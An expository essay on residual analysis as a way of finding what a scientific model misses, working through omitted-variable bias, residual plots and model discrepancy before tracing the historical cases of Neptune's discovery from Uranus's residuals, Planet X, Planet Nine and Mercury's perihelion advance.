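# Residual analysis: how sciences find what a model of a system misses

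## What a residual is and how it can reveal a missing variable

Residual analysis is the study of what remains in a set of observations after subtracting a model's predictions. Astronomers, economists and geneticists use it, and more recently so do researchers who try to explain what happens inside language models. The reasoning is much the same in each field. When a model gets most of a phenomenon right, whatever it lacks can show up only in the remainder. In the most famous success, astronomers found Neptune in 1846 by using small errors in the predicted path of Uranus.

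A residual is the observed value minus the value a model predicts. If a model predicts that a house will sell for $300,000 and it sells for $320,000, the residual is $20,000. The prediction rarely comes from a single equation. To predict where a planet will appear tonight, an astronomer needs a law of gravity, the masses of the other planets, a starting position and a correction for the bending of light in the atmosphere. The baseline is the whole prediction, including these inputs and corrections. Because the residual is the difference between the observation and the baseline, an error in the baseline changes it as much as an equal error in the observation.

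Almost every residual includes some noise, which is scatter that nobody could predict from anything else they know, such as small random errors in reading a dial. A completely correct model would leave only noise. A residual is structured if someone could partly predict it from the time or place of the observation, the model's inputs or other residuals, and this structure is a sign that something is wrong somewhere.

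Variance explained is the usual measure of how much a model gets right. One squares the residuals and adds them up, then does the same for the outcome's deviations from its own average. Dividing the first sum by the second gives the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = (sum of squared residuals) ÷ (sum of squared deviations of the outcome from its mean)

variance explained = 1 − FVU

A model with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.1 accounts for 90% of the outcome's variance. The FVU measures only how much variance is left over. The remaining 10% could be pure noise, or it could come from one large cause that nobody has thought of.

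### Herschel's residual phenomena and Mill's method

The astronomer John Herschel described the procedure in 1831, in *A Preliminary Discourse on the Study of Natural Philosophy*. He argued that most natural phenomena have several causes, so the investigator should estimate the effect of every known cause, subtract it, and study the "residual phenomenon" that remains. He thought the science of his day advanced mainly this way.

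Herschel's first example was Encke's comet. It had returned many times close to the predicted date, and gravity seemed to explain its motion fully. But strict calculation left a small residual, because the comet kept returning slightly early. Herschel attributed this to the resistance of a thin medium filling space. The residual was real, but astronomers have since dropped the medium and explain the early returns by the push of gas escaping from the comet itself.

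Another of his examples is better supported. François Arago hung a magnetic needle by a silk thread and set it swinging. It came to rest much sooner above a copper plate than without one. Air resistance and the stiffness of the thread slow the needle either way. Arago had measured this baseline by watching the needle without the copper, so the rest of the slowing had to come from the plate. The comet's baseline had to be calculated, because nobody could remove the Sun's gravity.

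John Stuart Mill made this procedure a rule of logic in *A System of Logic* (1843) and called it the "method of residues". If causes A, B and C precede effects a, b and c, and earlier work has shown that A produces a and B produces b, then subtracting a and b leaves c as the effect of C. The encyclopedia article *Mill's Methods of Induction* treats this as a variant of a simpler test, which compares a case where the suspected cause is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent. In the method of residues, as with the comet, the investigator constructs the case without the cause from known laws instead of observing it.

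Mill saw that the conclusion is reliable only if the earlier results are right and C is the only cause still unaccounted for. Since nobody can be sure that no other cause remains, he also wanted C to be produced and tested on its own, or its effect to be derived from established laws. In *J.S. Mill's Canons of Induction*, Steffen Ducheyne compares editions of the *System* and finds that Mill at first thought his methods gave certainty but later treated their results as provisional, partly because real cases so rarely meet the ideal conditions.

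Subtracting known effects also requires the effects to be additive. Mill contrasted mechanics, where two forces on a body each have their full effect, with chemistry, where hydrogen and oxygen combine into water, which has the properties of neither. Suppose that fertiliser alone adds one tonne to a field's harvest, irrigation alone adds one tonne, and the two together add four. Subtracting the separate effects leaves two tonnes unexplained, but a search for a third cause would find nothing, because the surplus comes from the combination. *Mill's Methods of Induction* points out that where causes can combine like this, we can conclude only that the extra factor made the difference given the others present, since it might do nothing without them.

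### A missing variable worked by hand

Even when effects do add up, a missing variable can hide. Four made-up observations are enough to show how. Let the truth be

y = 2x + 3z

with no noise at all, and let an investigator who has never heard of z fit the model y = bx. The standard method, least squares, picks the slope b that makes the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. All the variables here average zero, so the line needs no intercept, and the best slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x².

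Let x = (−1, −1, 1, 1) and z = (−1, 1, −1, 1). Then y = 2x + 3z = (−5, 1, −1, 5). Suppose a model leaves out z and fits y using x alone. The products xy add up to 8 and the squares of x add up to 4, so the fitted slope is 2, which is the true coefficient of x. The model predicts (−2, −2, 2, 2), and the residuals are (−3, 3, −3, 3), which is exactly 3z. An investigator who plotted these residuals against a list of candidate causes that included z would see that they rise in proportion to z.

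That result depends on x and z being unrelated. The table shows the same calculation, with the same x, for a z that partly moves with x and for a z identical to x.

| z | y | Fitted slope | Residuals | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1, −1, 1) | (−5, 1, −1, 5) | 2 | (−3, 3, −3, 3) | 31% |
| (−1, 0, 0, 1) | (−5, −2, 2, 5) | 3.5 | (−1.5, 1.5, −1.5, 1.5) | 84% |
| (−1, −1, 1, 1) | (−5, −5, 5, 5) | 5 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 100% |

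The true coefficient of x is 2 in every row. The fitted slope climbs away from it because x, where it moves together with z, gets the credit for what z does. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias, and its size follows a simple rule. Let d be the slope from fitting z itself on x, which is 0, 0.5 and 1 in the three rows. Then

fitted slope = 2 + 3d

residuals = 3(z − dx)

The second formula matters most for finding a missing variable because it shows which part of z reaches the residuals. That part is z minus dx, which no multiple of x can reproduce. The slope absorbs the rest. When z equals x, nothing reaches the residuals, and a model that leaves out the larger of the two causes still fits perfectly, so a zero residual does not prove that a model is complete.

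A high share of variance explained doesn't guarantee an accurate coefficient either. Down the table, that share rises from 31% to 100% while the coefficient gets worse. The perfect fit fails as soon as x and z differ. If we add an observation with x = 1 and z = −1, the true outcome is −1 but the model with slope 5 predicts 5, so the residual is −6. This is one reason scientists value experiments, in which they can set x independently of z. Astronomers and economists mostly have to wait for circumstances in which x and z differ.

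### Plots that bring out structure

An investigator usually begins by plotting the residuals against another quantity, such as time or the fitted values. In a plot against time, the investigator looks for a drift, a sudden step, or a long run of residuals on the same side of zero. Statisticians also have formal tests for such patterns. In a plot against the fitted values, a bend suggests that the relationship is not a straight line, and a fan shape means that the scatter grows with the size of the prediction.

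Some patterns in residual plots come from the arithmetic alone. Least squares with an intercept makes the residuals have zero correlation with every input in the model, so a plot of residuals against one of those inputs can show a curve but never an overall slope. A plot of residuals against the observed outcome slopes upward whenever the fit is imperfect, even if the model is correct, because the noise is part of both the residual and the outcome.

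The most informative plot for finding a missing variable is one of the residuals against a candidate that the model leaves out. The plot can understate the variable's effect, as the middle row of the table shows. Plotting the residuals (−1.5, 1.5, −1.5, 1.5) against z = (−1, 0, 0, 1) gives a best-fit line with a slope of 1.5, half the true coefficient of 3. The slope is too small because fitting the model removed the part of z that x can reproduce from the residuals, but not from the z on the horizontal axis.

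The added-variable plot fixes this by removing the linear effect of x from both y and z. It plots the residuals from fitting y on x against the residuals from fitting z on x, which here are (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The points fall on a line with a slope of exactly 3. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem guarantees that the slope in an added-variable plot equals the coefficient of z in a fit of y on x and z together. If z is identical to x, its residuals are all zero and the data contain no information about its separate effect. The method also requires someone to have thought of z and measured it.

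In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small data sets, now called Anscombe's quartet, that are the standard argument for plotting residuals. Each set has eleven points, and in each the fitted line is close to y = 3 + 0.5x and explains 67% of the variance. The first set follows a straight line with ordinary noise, and its residuals show no pattern. The second follows a smooth curve. Its residuals form an arch, about −1.9 at both ends and up to 1.3 in the middle, so a straight line is the wrong law and the data contain hardly any noise. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope near 0.35, and one stray point raises the fitted slope to 0.5. One would suspect that the stray point is a bad measurement.

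The fourth set is the hardest to check with residuals. Ten of its points share the value x = 8, and the other is at x = 19. The fitted line must pass through the point at x = 19, so that point's residual is zero whatever its y value. The slope depends entirely on this one observation, and the residuals cannot show whether that observation is reliable.

### Models with a term for their own error

The straight line in the second of Anscombe's sets is wrong in a way that no choice of slope can mend. Statisticians who work with large scientific simulations face the same problem in a less visible form. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, considered how to calibrate a simulator, that is, how to choose the unknown numbers in it so that its output matches observations. The usual practice was to tune the simulator until it fitted and then to predict with the tuned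 version. They proposed to allow also for whatever mismatch remained at the best-fitting values, and tried the method on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. In its simplest form the idea is one equation:

outcome = model(x, parameters) + discrepancy(x) + noise

The discrepancy is the gap between reality and the model when the parameters have their true values, and it is an unknown function of x. Tuning shrinks the residuals by moving the parameters away from those values, so the residuals after tuning understate the discrepancy, just as the residuals in the middle row of the table understate 3z.

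*Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) examines how a model's omissions affect its parameters. Its example is an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work, and *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives the figures. The model is a straight line through zero. Its slope represents the machine's efficiency before friction matters, which is 0.65. Friction takes a growing share as effort increases, so the actual work done is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

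Fitting the line to 91 observations with x between 0.1 and 4 gives a slope of 0.571 with an uncertainty of 0.012. The true value is more than six times that uncertainty away. More data make matters worse, because the estimate settles at 0.565 while the uncertainty shrinks towards zero. The estimate also depends on the range of x. With unlimited data, it is 0.605 for x between 0.1 and 2, and 0.529 for x between 2 and 6. A supposed constant that changes with the range of the data is a warning sign, even when the residuals show no visible pattern.

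The same numbers show that a fitted line can hide much of the effect of a missing variable. At x = 4 the machine does 0.43 units less work than the frictionless ideal, but the line with slope 0.565 misses by only 0.09. At x = 1 the machine falls short of the ideal by 0.03, but the residual is positive, at 0.05. Reading the residuals directly as the effect of friction would therefore give the wrong size at x = 4 and the wrong sign at x = 1.

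Adding the discrepancy term helps only partly. The researchers first described it by a Gaussian process, a standard way to represent an unknown smooth curve by how closely its values at neighbouring points should agree. The estimate of the slope became much less certain, which is an improvement, but it still missed 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data were good and improved with more observations, but predictions far outside it were unreliable. A later theoretical paper, *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017), likewise finds the approach sounder for predicting outcomes than for estimating parameters.

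The equation alone doesn't determine the slope. For any slope, the discrepancy can be defined as reality minus the model with that slope, so that model and discrepancy add up to reality exactly. Even unlimited data would determine only their sum, not how to split it between them. This is the same problem as z = x, with an unknown curve in place of z. Only outside knowledge can settle the split. An engineer would know, for example, that the machine loses nothing to friction at zero effort and loses more as effort increases. Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan recovered the true slope only when they gave the discrepancy realistic constraints of this sort.

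### Four sources of a structured residual

O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, lists wrong inputs, wrong or incomplete science, and bugs as causes of discrepancy. The engineering paper *Learning model discrepancy* (2021) mentions numerical approximations, and assumptions that hold in one setting but fail in another. All of these can make the model's output wrong. Observations can also be wrong, and an instrument error that repeats does not average out as noise does. The possible causes fall into four groups, according to what an investigator would have to correct.

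The model may lack a variable, as the fits above lacked z, and need a new input. Or it may have every input it needs but combine them with the wrong formula. The imaginary machine is an example of the second case. The effect of friction there depends only on effort, x, so a curve in x can account for it without a new measurement, even though friction could be called a missing cause.

A faulty measurement creates a pattern in the observations, as when a scale slowly drifts out of adjustment. A second instrument of a different design would not show the same pattern. With a faulty baseline, the law and the observations are sound, but the prediction is wrong because of an incorrect input, a missing correction or a programming mistake. Recomputing the prediction independently is the way to find such an error.

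The shape of a residual often fits several possible causes. Suppose the measured position of a star swings back and forth around its predicted position once a year. An unseen companion that circles the star once a year would produce this pattern, but so would a telescope mount that expands every summer, or a small error in the figures for the Earth's orbit that the astronomer entered in the baseline.

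## Uranus and the discovery of Neptune

William Herschel, John Herschel's father, discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then found that earlier observers had recorded it many times since 1690, mistaking it for a star. These sightings should have made its orbit easy to calculate, because they extended the record back by 91 years, longer than the 84 years Uranus takes to circle the Sun.

Alexis Bouvard published tables of Uranus's positions in 1821, but he could not fit one orbit to all the observations. An orbit that suited the modern observations missed the old ones, and a compromise between them suited the modern ones badly. He dropped the old observations. According to MacTutor's *Mathematical discovery of planets*, he left for the future the question of whether they were wrong or some "foreign and unperceived cause" had acted on the planet. Within a few years, Uranus was drifting away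 from his new tables as well.

### The residuals before and after 1781

In the summer of 1845 François Arago, then director of the Paris Observatory, urged the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier to take up the problem. Le Verrier began with the baseline, recalculating how Jupiter and Saturn disturb the motion of Uranus. *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited* (2024), which simulates the planets' motions, finds that Jupiter disturbs Uranus most, Saturn less and Neptune least. A modest mistake in the two larger effects could therefore look like a new cause. Le Verrier also recalculated the positions of Uranus from the old sightings and 262 modern observations. Laskar (2017) recounts in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* that this work noticeably reduced the error for 1845, but the remaining error was still far larger than any error of observation.

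The table gives the residuals from Le Verrier's provisional orbit, which includes the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn. They come from his 1846 memoir, *Recherches sur les mouvements de la planète Herschel (dite Uranus)*. The signs are reversed here because he subtracted the observation from the prediction. The residuals are errors, in arcseconds, in the planet's longitude, which is its direction as seen from the Sun. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and the full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds wide. Le Verrier interpolated some of the values between observations.

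| Before 1781 | Residual (arcseconds) | After 1781 | Residual (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1690 | +63.1 | 1789 | +28.6 |
| 1712 | +59.9 | 1803 | +33.6 |
| 1715 | +64.6 | 1817 | +32.3 |
| 1747 | −34.8 | 1831 | −3.4 |
| 1754 | −32.8 | 1838 | −50.0 |
| 1761 | −24.7 | 1845 | −110.5 |

The last three rows show why no single orbit could fit both periods. An ellipse in a known plane has four adjustable numbers: the planet's starting position, its average speed, the eccentricity (how far the ellipse departs from a circle) and the direction of the point nearest the Sun. A small error in the speed makes the residual drift steadily, while small errors in the other three produce a pattern that repeats every orbit. The dates in each of these rows are 84 years apart, so if only the ellipse were wrong, the residual should change by nearly the same amount in all three, but it changes by +31, −17 and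 −86 arcseconds.

Even on their own, the modern observations did not fit an ellipse. When Le Verrier fitted the best ellipse to the observations from 1781 to 1845, the residual for 1845 shrank to about 6 arcseconds, but a residual of 20.5 arcseconds appeared in 1781–82. He thought ten careful measurements from Greenwich could not have an average error that large.

He also calculated how much of the misfit could be due to errors in the observations. He used four dates to fix the ellipse, then combined the equations for the other dates into a quantity that should have been zero but came to 356 arcseconds. He allowed an error of 4 arcseconds in each modern position and up to 15 in the position for 1715, and assumed that every error acted in the direction that would explain the most misfit. Together, the errors accounted for at most 92 arcseconds, which left at least 264 for some unknown influence.

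### Weighing the rival explanations

That calculation ruled out the idea that the old observations were to blame. The old observers had used cruder instruments, but three sightings from 1715 agreed closely with one another. John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician working on the problem independently, took a similar view. In *Sur les perturbations d'Uranus*, the French translation of his memoir, he calls the old sightings much less exact than modern ones but still valid.

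Some astronomers had suggested that a thin medium in space was slowing Uranus, as John Herschel believed was happening to Encke's comet. Le Verrier replied that astronomers had barely detected such resistance even in the least dense bodies, which it should affect most. Others proposed a large undiscovered moon. A moon would make Uranus swing back and forth over a short period, but the residuals changed over decades. Observers also should have seen a moon heavy enough to cause the residuals.

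A more interesting possibility was that a comet had struck Uranus and knocked it from one ellipse to another, because an ellipse fitted the observations from 1781 to 1820 fairly well. But a single collision would leave one ellipse before it and one after it, so the observations from this middle period should have fitted the same ellipse as either the earlier or the later ones, and they did not.

The remaining alternative to a planet was that gravity departs from Newton's law at great distances. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, took this seriously. He asked both Adams and Le Verrier whether a new planet would also explain the errors in Uranus's distance from the Sun, a question MacTutor describes as a way to tell the two theories apart. Adams did not answer, while Le Verrier replied at once and convinced him. Le Verrier had set the idea aside because astronomers had blamed the law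 of gravity for earlier anomalies, and closer study had always vindicated it. He would change the law only after every other explanation had failed. This was a rule for the order in which to try explanations, not direct evidence that the law held so far from the Sun.

The remaining explanation was an unseen planet. Le Verrier narrowed down its location by considering what else it would disturb. A planet inside Saturn's orbit would disturb Saturn more than Uranus. A planet close to Uranus, on either side, would have to be light and would affect Uranus only during a brief approach. A planet at three times Uranus's distance from the Sun would need so much mass that it would also noticeably disturb Saturn. He therefore looked for the planet at about twice Uranus's distance.

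### Solving for two orbits at once

Astronomers routinely calculated how one known planet disturbs another, but Le Verrier and Adams had to work backwards from the disturbance to an unknown planet. They could not read the disturbance directly from the residuals, because every ellipse fitted to Uranus's observed positions had already absorbed part of Neptune's effect, an instance of omitted-variable bias. To isolate the disturbance they needed Uranus's true ellipse, which they could not find without first subtracting the disturbance.

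Following a 1990 analysis by Lai and colleagues, Krajnović (2016) reports in *The contrivance of Neptune* that Neptune's pull by itself would shift Uranus by almost 550 arcseconds. A change in the shape of Uranus's ellipse produces a shift of about 500 arcseconds. In the early 1800s the two shifts nearly cancelled, so astronomers saw only the remaining 50 to 100 arcseconds.

The solution was to fit both orbits together, with one equation for each date:

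residual = effect of corrections to Uranus's ellipse + effect of the new planet + noise

Le Verrier's first calculation shows how this worked.

1. He assumed the distance. The Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern with no theory behind it, gives the planets' distances from the Sun as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with n = 6 for Uranus. The unit is the astronomical unit (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The next planet should be at 38.8 AU, and he took twice Uranus's distance, about 38 AU. This also fixed how long the planet takes to circle the Sun. He placed its orbit in the plane of the Earth's orbit, since Uranus showed no unexplained motion out of that plane.
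2. Eight unknowns remained. Four were the corrections to Uranus's ellipse. The others were the new planet's mass, eccentricity, direction of closest approach to the Sun, and position on a starting date.
3. He wrote eight equations, for dates 14 years apart from 1747 to 1845. By combining the mass with the eccentricity and the direction of closest approach, he made seven of the unknowns enter as simple multiples. The starting position did not, because it sat inside sines and cosines.
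4. He guessed the starting position, solved for the other seven unknowns, and checked whether the eighth equation held. If it failed, he tried another position.

In one of Le Verrier's equations, a planet with one ten-thousandth of the Sun's mass shifted Uranus by almost 58 arcseconds, but after he eliminated the other unknowns, the same mass made a difference of only 12. He concluded that 98 years of observations were barely enough, and repeated the work with sightings going back to 1690. On 1 June 1846 he announced a longitude of 325° for the start of 1847, with an error that Krajnović puts at about 10°.

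Le Verrier then let the distance vary as well. On 31 August 1846 he published a full orbit with an average distance of 36.15 AU and a longitude of 326°32′. Laskar reports that including this planet cut the residuals of Uranus to a few arcseconds for both old and new observations. Adams had also begun by assuming twice Uranus's distance. He disliked this arbitrary assumption, and in September he sent Airy a revised solution with a smaller distance.

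Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September and searched that night. His assistant Heinrich d'Arrest suggested comparing the sky with a new star chart, and they soon found an object that was not on the chart, less than one degree from the predicted place. The next night it had moved. In Cambridge, James Challis had already recorded Neptune twice in August during a search that Airy had prompted, but he had not compared his records closely enough to notice.

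### A good direction from a wrong orbit

The table compares the predictions with Neptune's actual values. The figures come from Krajnović, with the masses converted to multiples of the Earth's. Adams's longitude is from his first solution, and the rest of his column is from his revised one.

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude at discovery | 325°58′ | 328°41′ | 326°57′ |
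| Average distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Distance at discovery (AU) | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| Eccentricity | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Time to circle the Sun (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |

Adams's longitude calls for some caution because historians dispute the date of the note that contains it, and his other predictions ranged over some 20°. He also published none of his predictions before the discovery.

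Adams and Le Verrier got Neptune's direction nearly right and its orbit badly wrong because the residuals constrained the direction much more tightly. Uranus moves faster than Neptune and overtook it in 1822. Neptune pulled Uranus forward before then and backward afterwards. A planet in another part of the sky would have caused this reversal at a different time, so the date of the reversal shows where Neptune was.

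An error in the predicted planet's mass could compensate for an error in its distance, because a heavier planet farther away can pull on Uranus about as hard as a lighter one nearby. In *Sur la planète Neptune* (1848), Le Verrier admitted that he had placed Neptune a little too far out and made it a little too heavy, and argued that one error had offset the other.

The error in eccentricity also partly offset the error in distance. Neptune's orbit is almost a circle, but the predicted orbits were elongated enough to bring the planet unusually close to the Sun in the decades when its pull on Uranus was strongest. Le Verrier's planet had an average distance of 36 AU from the Sun but was at 32.3 AU in 1822, when Neptune was actually at about 30 AU. He estimated that Neptune had noticeably disturbed Uranus only from 1812 to 1842, while Neptune covered a sixth of its orbit. Many ellipses nearly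 coincide over so short an arc and separate beyond it. His error in direction was 3.7° for 1812 and only 0.2° for 1842, but it grew to 6.6° when he extended the orbit back to 1797.

### Peirce and the "happy accident"

The American astronomer Sears Cook Walker found that a French observer had recorded Neptune in 1795. This gave him a baseline of fifty years, enough to calculate a proper orbit, and in February 1847 he published one that was nearly circular, at about 30 AU. The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce checked the result and in March told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that Neptune was not the planet the calculations had pointed to, and that "its discovery by Galle must be regarded as a happy accident". Kent (2011), in *The curious aftermath of Neptune’s discovery*, describes how the announcement alarmed Peirce's colleagues. Harvard's president asked him to suppress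 it because it was so improbable, and Peirce replied that an error in his calculations was more improbable still.

Peirce's case was stronger than the phrase suggests. Le Verrier had stated that the planet's average distance from the Sun must lie between 35.04 and 37.90 AU, and Neptune's lies far outside that range. Peirce also noted that Neptune takes almost exactly twice as long as Uranus to circle the Sun, while Le Verrier's predicted planet would take about two and a half times as long. When two periods are close to a simple ratio, the planets pull on each other at the same places in their orbits and the effects build up, so the two orbits should disturb Uranus in different ways. Le Verrier had not allowed for this.

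In reply, the German mathematician Carl Jacobi called Peirce's claim a "monstrous assertion", and Adams thought it rested on an incomplete understanding of how planets disturb one another. Airy, however, accepted that Peirce had proved Le Verrier's orbit wrong, and Carl Friedrich Gauss respected Peirce's position. In Paris in 1848, the physicist Jacques Babinet declared that nobody still believed the predicted planet and the real one to be the same, and proposed another planet beyond Neptune to account for the difference.

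Le Verrier answered Babinet that the disturbances could reveal only the planet's direction, distance and mass during the years when it was acting on Uranus, and that it was unreasonable to demand its position a century earlier. He got the direction right to within one degree, which a random guess along the planets' path would do about once in 180 tries. But his argument does not justify the limits he had published for the distance, which were much too narrow.

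William Lassell discovered Neptune's moon Triton in October 1846, and its motion gave a measurement of Neptune's mass that did not depend on Uranus. Using that mass, Peirce confirmed that the real Neptune accounted for the residuals of Uranus. According to Krajnović, it even explained the 1690 sighting, which had fitted worst in both Adams's and Le Verrier's solutions. The discovery depended partly on timing, since Uranus overtakes Neptune only about once in 171 years.

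### Planet X and Planet Nine

The later discovery of Pluto really was an accident. Small residuals in Uranus's motion remained after astronomers had accounted for Neptune. From these the American astronomer Percival Lowell predicted a "Planet X", and in 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto while looking for it at Lowell's observatory. But according to MacTutor, Ernest Brown reviewed Lowell's data and showed that they could not have supported a correct prediction. Pluto also proved far too light to disturb Uranus noticeably. The supposed residuals came from an inaccurate mass for Neptune in the baseline, and they disappeared once the Voyager 2 spacecraft had supplied a better one in 1989.

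Planet Nine is a proposed planet inferred from a pattern among several orbits instead of position errors in one. In 2016 Konstantin Batygin and Michael Brown examined six very distant bodies beyond Neptune whose long, narrow orbits point in roughly the same direction and tilt in a similar way. They put the probability of such an arrangement arising by chance at 0.007%, and proposed that a planet of about ten Earth masses keeps the orbits aligned.

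The main objection is that the apparent clustering may come from how astronomers find these bodies. They are bright enough to see only near their closest approach to the Sun, and telescopes search some parts of the sky more than others. A survey that looks mostly in one direction will find mostly orbits that point that way, even if the orbits of the whole population point in all directions. In 2021 Kevin Napier and colleagues allowed for this bias in a sample of 14 bodies from three surveys and found the sample consistent with no clustering. Their result does not rule out the planet, because a real pattern could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

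By 2024 Brown and colleagues had used images from three sky surveys to exclude about 78% of the orbits and brightnesses they thought likely for the planet. The next large test is the ten-year survey planned for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in 2025. The survey could photograph the planet. It should also find many additional distant bodies under known search conditions, so that astronomers can check whether the clustering is real.

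## Mercury's orbit and the choice between a new body and a new law

In 1859 Le Verrier found another residual, this time in Mercury's motion, and again proposed an unseen planet to explain it. Astronomers looked for that planet for half a century without success. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the residual with a new law of gravity.

The perihelion is the point of a planet's orbit nearest the Sun. If only the Sun pulled on Mercury, with a force that weakened exactly as the square of the distance, Mercury would keep tracing the same ellipse, so its perihelion would never move. *Einstein’s perihelion formula and its generalization* (2025) points out that Newton already knew that a moving perihelion means either a different force law or other bodies pulling on the planet. Seen from the Earth, Mercury's perihelion advances by 5,599.7 arcseconds a century, a little over 1.5 degrees.

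### A budget for the perihelion

The table lists the parts of this advance in arcseconds per century. Le Verrier's figures come from Ni (2005), *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity*. The later figures, by the American astronomer Gerald Clemence, come from Berche and Medina (2024), *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*.

| Source of the advance | Le Verrier, 1859 | Clemence, 1947 |
|---|---|---|
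| Wobble of the Earth's axis | 5,025 | 5,025.6 |
| Venus | 280.6 | 277.9 |
| Jupiter | 152.6 | 153.6 |
| Earth | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Saturn | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Mars | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Other small effects | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Remainder | 38 | 42.6 |

Almost nine tenths of the total comes from the Earth's axis, which wobbles once in about 26,000 years and turns the direction from which astronomers measure longitude. An error of 1% in the correction for this wobble would be larger than the whole remainder. An error of 15% in the mass of Venus would be about as large as the remainder, but it would also spoil the predictions for the Earth and Mars, because Venus pulls on them too.

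The best observations came from transits, when Mercury crosses the face of the Sun. Transits happen only in November and May, when the planet is on opposite sides of its orbit. *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011) describes how Le Verrier compared the two groups. He had to correct the predicted longitude only slightly for eight November transits, but five May transits needed larger corrections that grew with time. An error in Mercury's average speed would have affected both groups similarly, while a slow turning of the ellipse would have made their errors increasingly different. A steady change in the eccentricity could also have contributed, but he neglected it based on 397 other observations from Paris. This left an extra perihelion advance of 38.3 arcseconds a century. According to Laskar, the fit was then so good that Le Verrier could not doubt the figure.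 Without the extra advance, he would have had to blame experienced observers such as Lalande and Cassini for errors of several minutes.

In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the figure to about 43 arcseconds a century, using newer transits and different planetary masses. The philosopher George Smith explains in *Closing the Loop* that turning an ellipse shifts the planet's observed position roughly in proportion to the eccentricity, which is 0.21 for Mercury. The 43 arcseconds therefore came from an observed error in longitude that grew by only about 9 arcseconds a century. The same turning would shift Venus, which has an eccentricity of 0.007, by less than 0.3 arcseconds.

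### Vulcan, rings and dust

Le Verrier suggested that a planet inside Mercury's orbit caused the advance. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier inspected the doctor's instruments in detail and supported the claim before the Academy of Sciences in January 1860. He named the planet Vulcan and estimated from the sighting that it had 1/17 of Mercury's mass. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that Vulcan would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass to cause the advance, and people might have seen a planet that size even in antiquity.

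Total eclipses gave astronomers a chance to search close to the Sun. After observing the 1878 eclipse from Wyoming, the American astronomer James Craig Watson announced that he had seen two planets. Most scientists rejected his claim, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Archives* (2000) suggests that he probably saw a pair of comets. Lick Observatory searched during later eclipses, up to 1908, and found no planet.

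A ring of many small bodies could have escaped these searches, so astronomers had to look for its effects on the planets' orbits. A ring heavy enough to turn Mercury's ellipse would also pull on Venus and slowly turn the plane of any orbit tilted to the ring. Smith reports that Newcomb reviewed the leading proposals in 1895 and rejected them all, many because they conflicted with the orbits of Venus, the Earth and Mars. One proposal attributed the turning of the ellipse to a bulge at the Sun's equator, but measurements of the Sun's outline ruled out a bulge of the required size.

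In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger proposed that dust between the planets was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Such dust was known to exist because it scatters sunlight, producing a faint glow called the zodiacal light. Seeliger could choose the dust's density and tilt to fit the planets' orbits, so those orbits were a weak test of his idea. A better test was to estimate the amount of dust from the light it gives off. Later measurements of this kind put its total mass at about that of a small asteroid, far too little to affect Mercury noticeably.

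### An altered exponent

In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens very slightly faster than the square of the distance. Newton had worked out how such a change would move the perihelion. If the force is proportional to 1/rᵏ and the orbit is nearly circular, the angle from one perihelion to the next is

angle = 360° ÷ √(3 − k)

When k is exactly 2, the angle is 360° and the ellipse stays still. Newcomb used k = 2.0000001612, which makes the angle larger by 0.1045 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the extra angle adds up to 43.4 arcseconds per century.

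Hall had chosen the exponent to fit Mercury's orbit, so it had to be tested on other orbits, where a law of gravity must also hold. For the other inner planets, the new exponent gave advances within the uncertainty of Newcomb's figures, and Newcomb adopted it for his planetary tables. The Moon was a stricter test because it circles the Earth about 1,337 times a century. Over a century, the new exponent would shift the nearest point of the Moon's orbit by an extra 140 arcseconds. By 1903 Ernest Brown had calculated the Moon's motion accurately enough to rule out so large a change.

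### Einstein's calculation

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, mass curves space and time. Einstein used the theory in *Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, from November 1915, to derive an extra advance for each orbit, in radians:

advance per orbit = 24π³a² ÷ [T²c²(1 − e²)]

Here a is half the length of the ellipse, T is the time of one orbit, e is the eccentricity and c is the speed of light, 2.998 × 10⁸ metres per second. For Mercury, a is 5.791 × 10¹⁰ metres, T is 87.97 days (7.601 × 10⁶ seconds) and e is 0.2056.

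1. The top of the fraction, 24π³a², is 2.496 × 10²⁴.
2. The bottom, T²c²(1 − e²), is 4.973 × 10³⁰.
3. Dividing gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, or 0.1035 arcseconds.
4. Multiplying by 415.2 orbits gives 43.0 arcseconds per century.

Astronomers had already measured the semi-major axis, period and eccentricity of Mercury's orbit, and physicists had measured the speed of light. Einstein therefore had no quantity to adjust, while Hall had chosen his exponent to give the right answer. The unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion that Einstein had to match was 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5.

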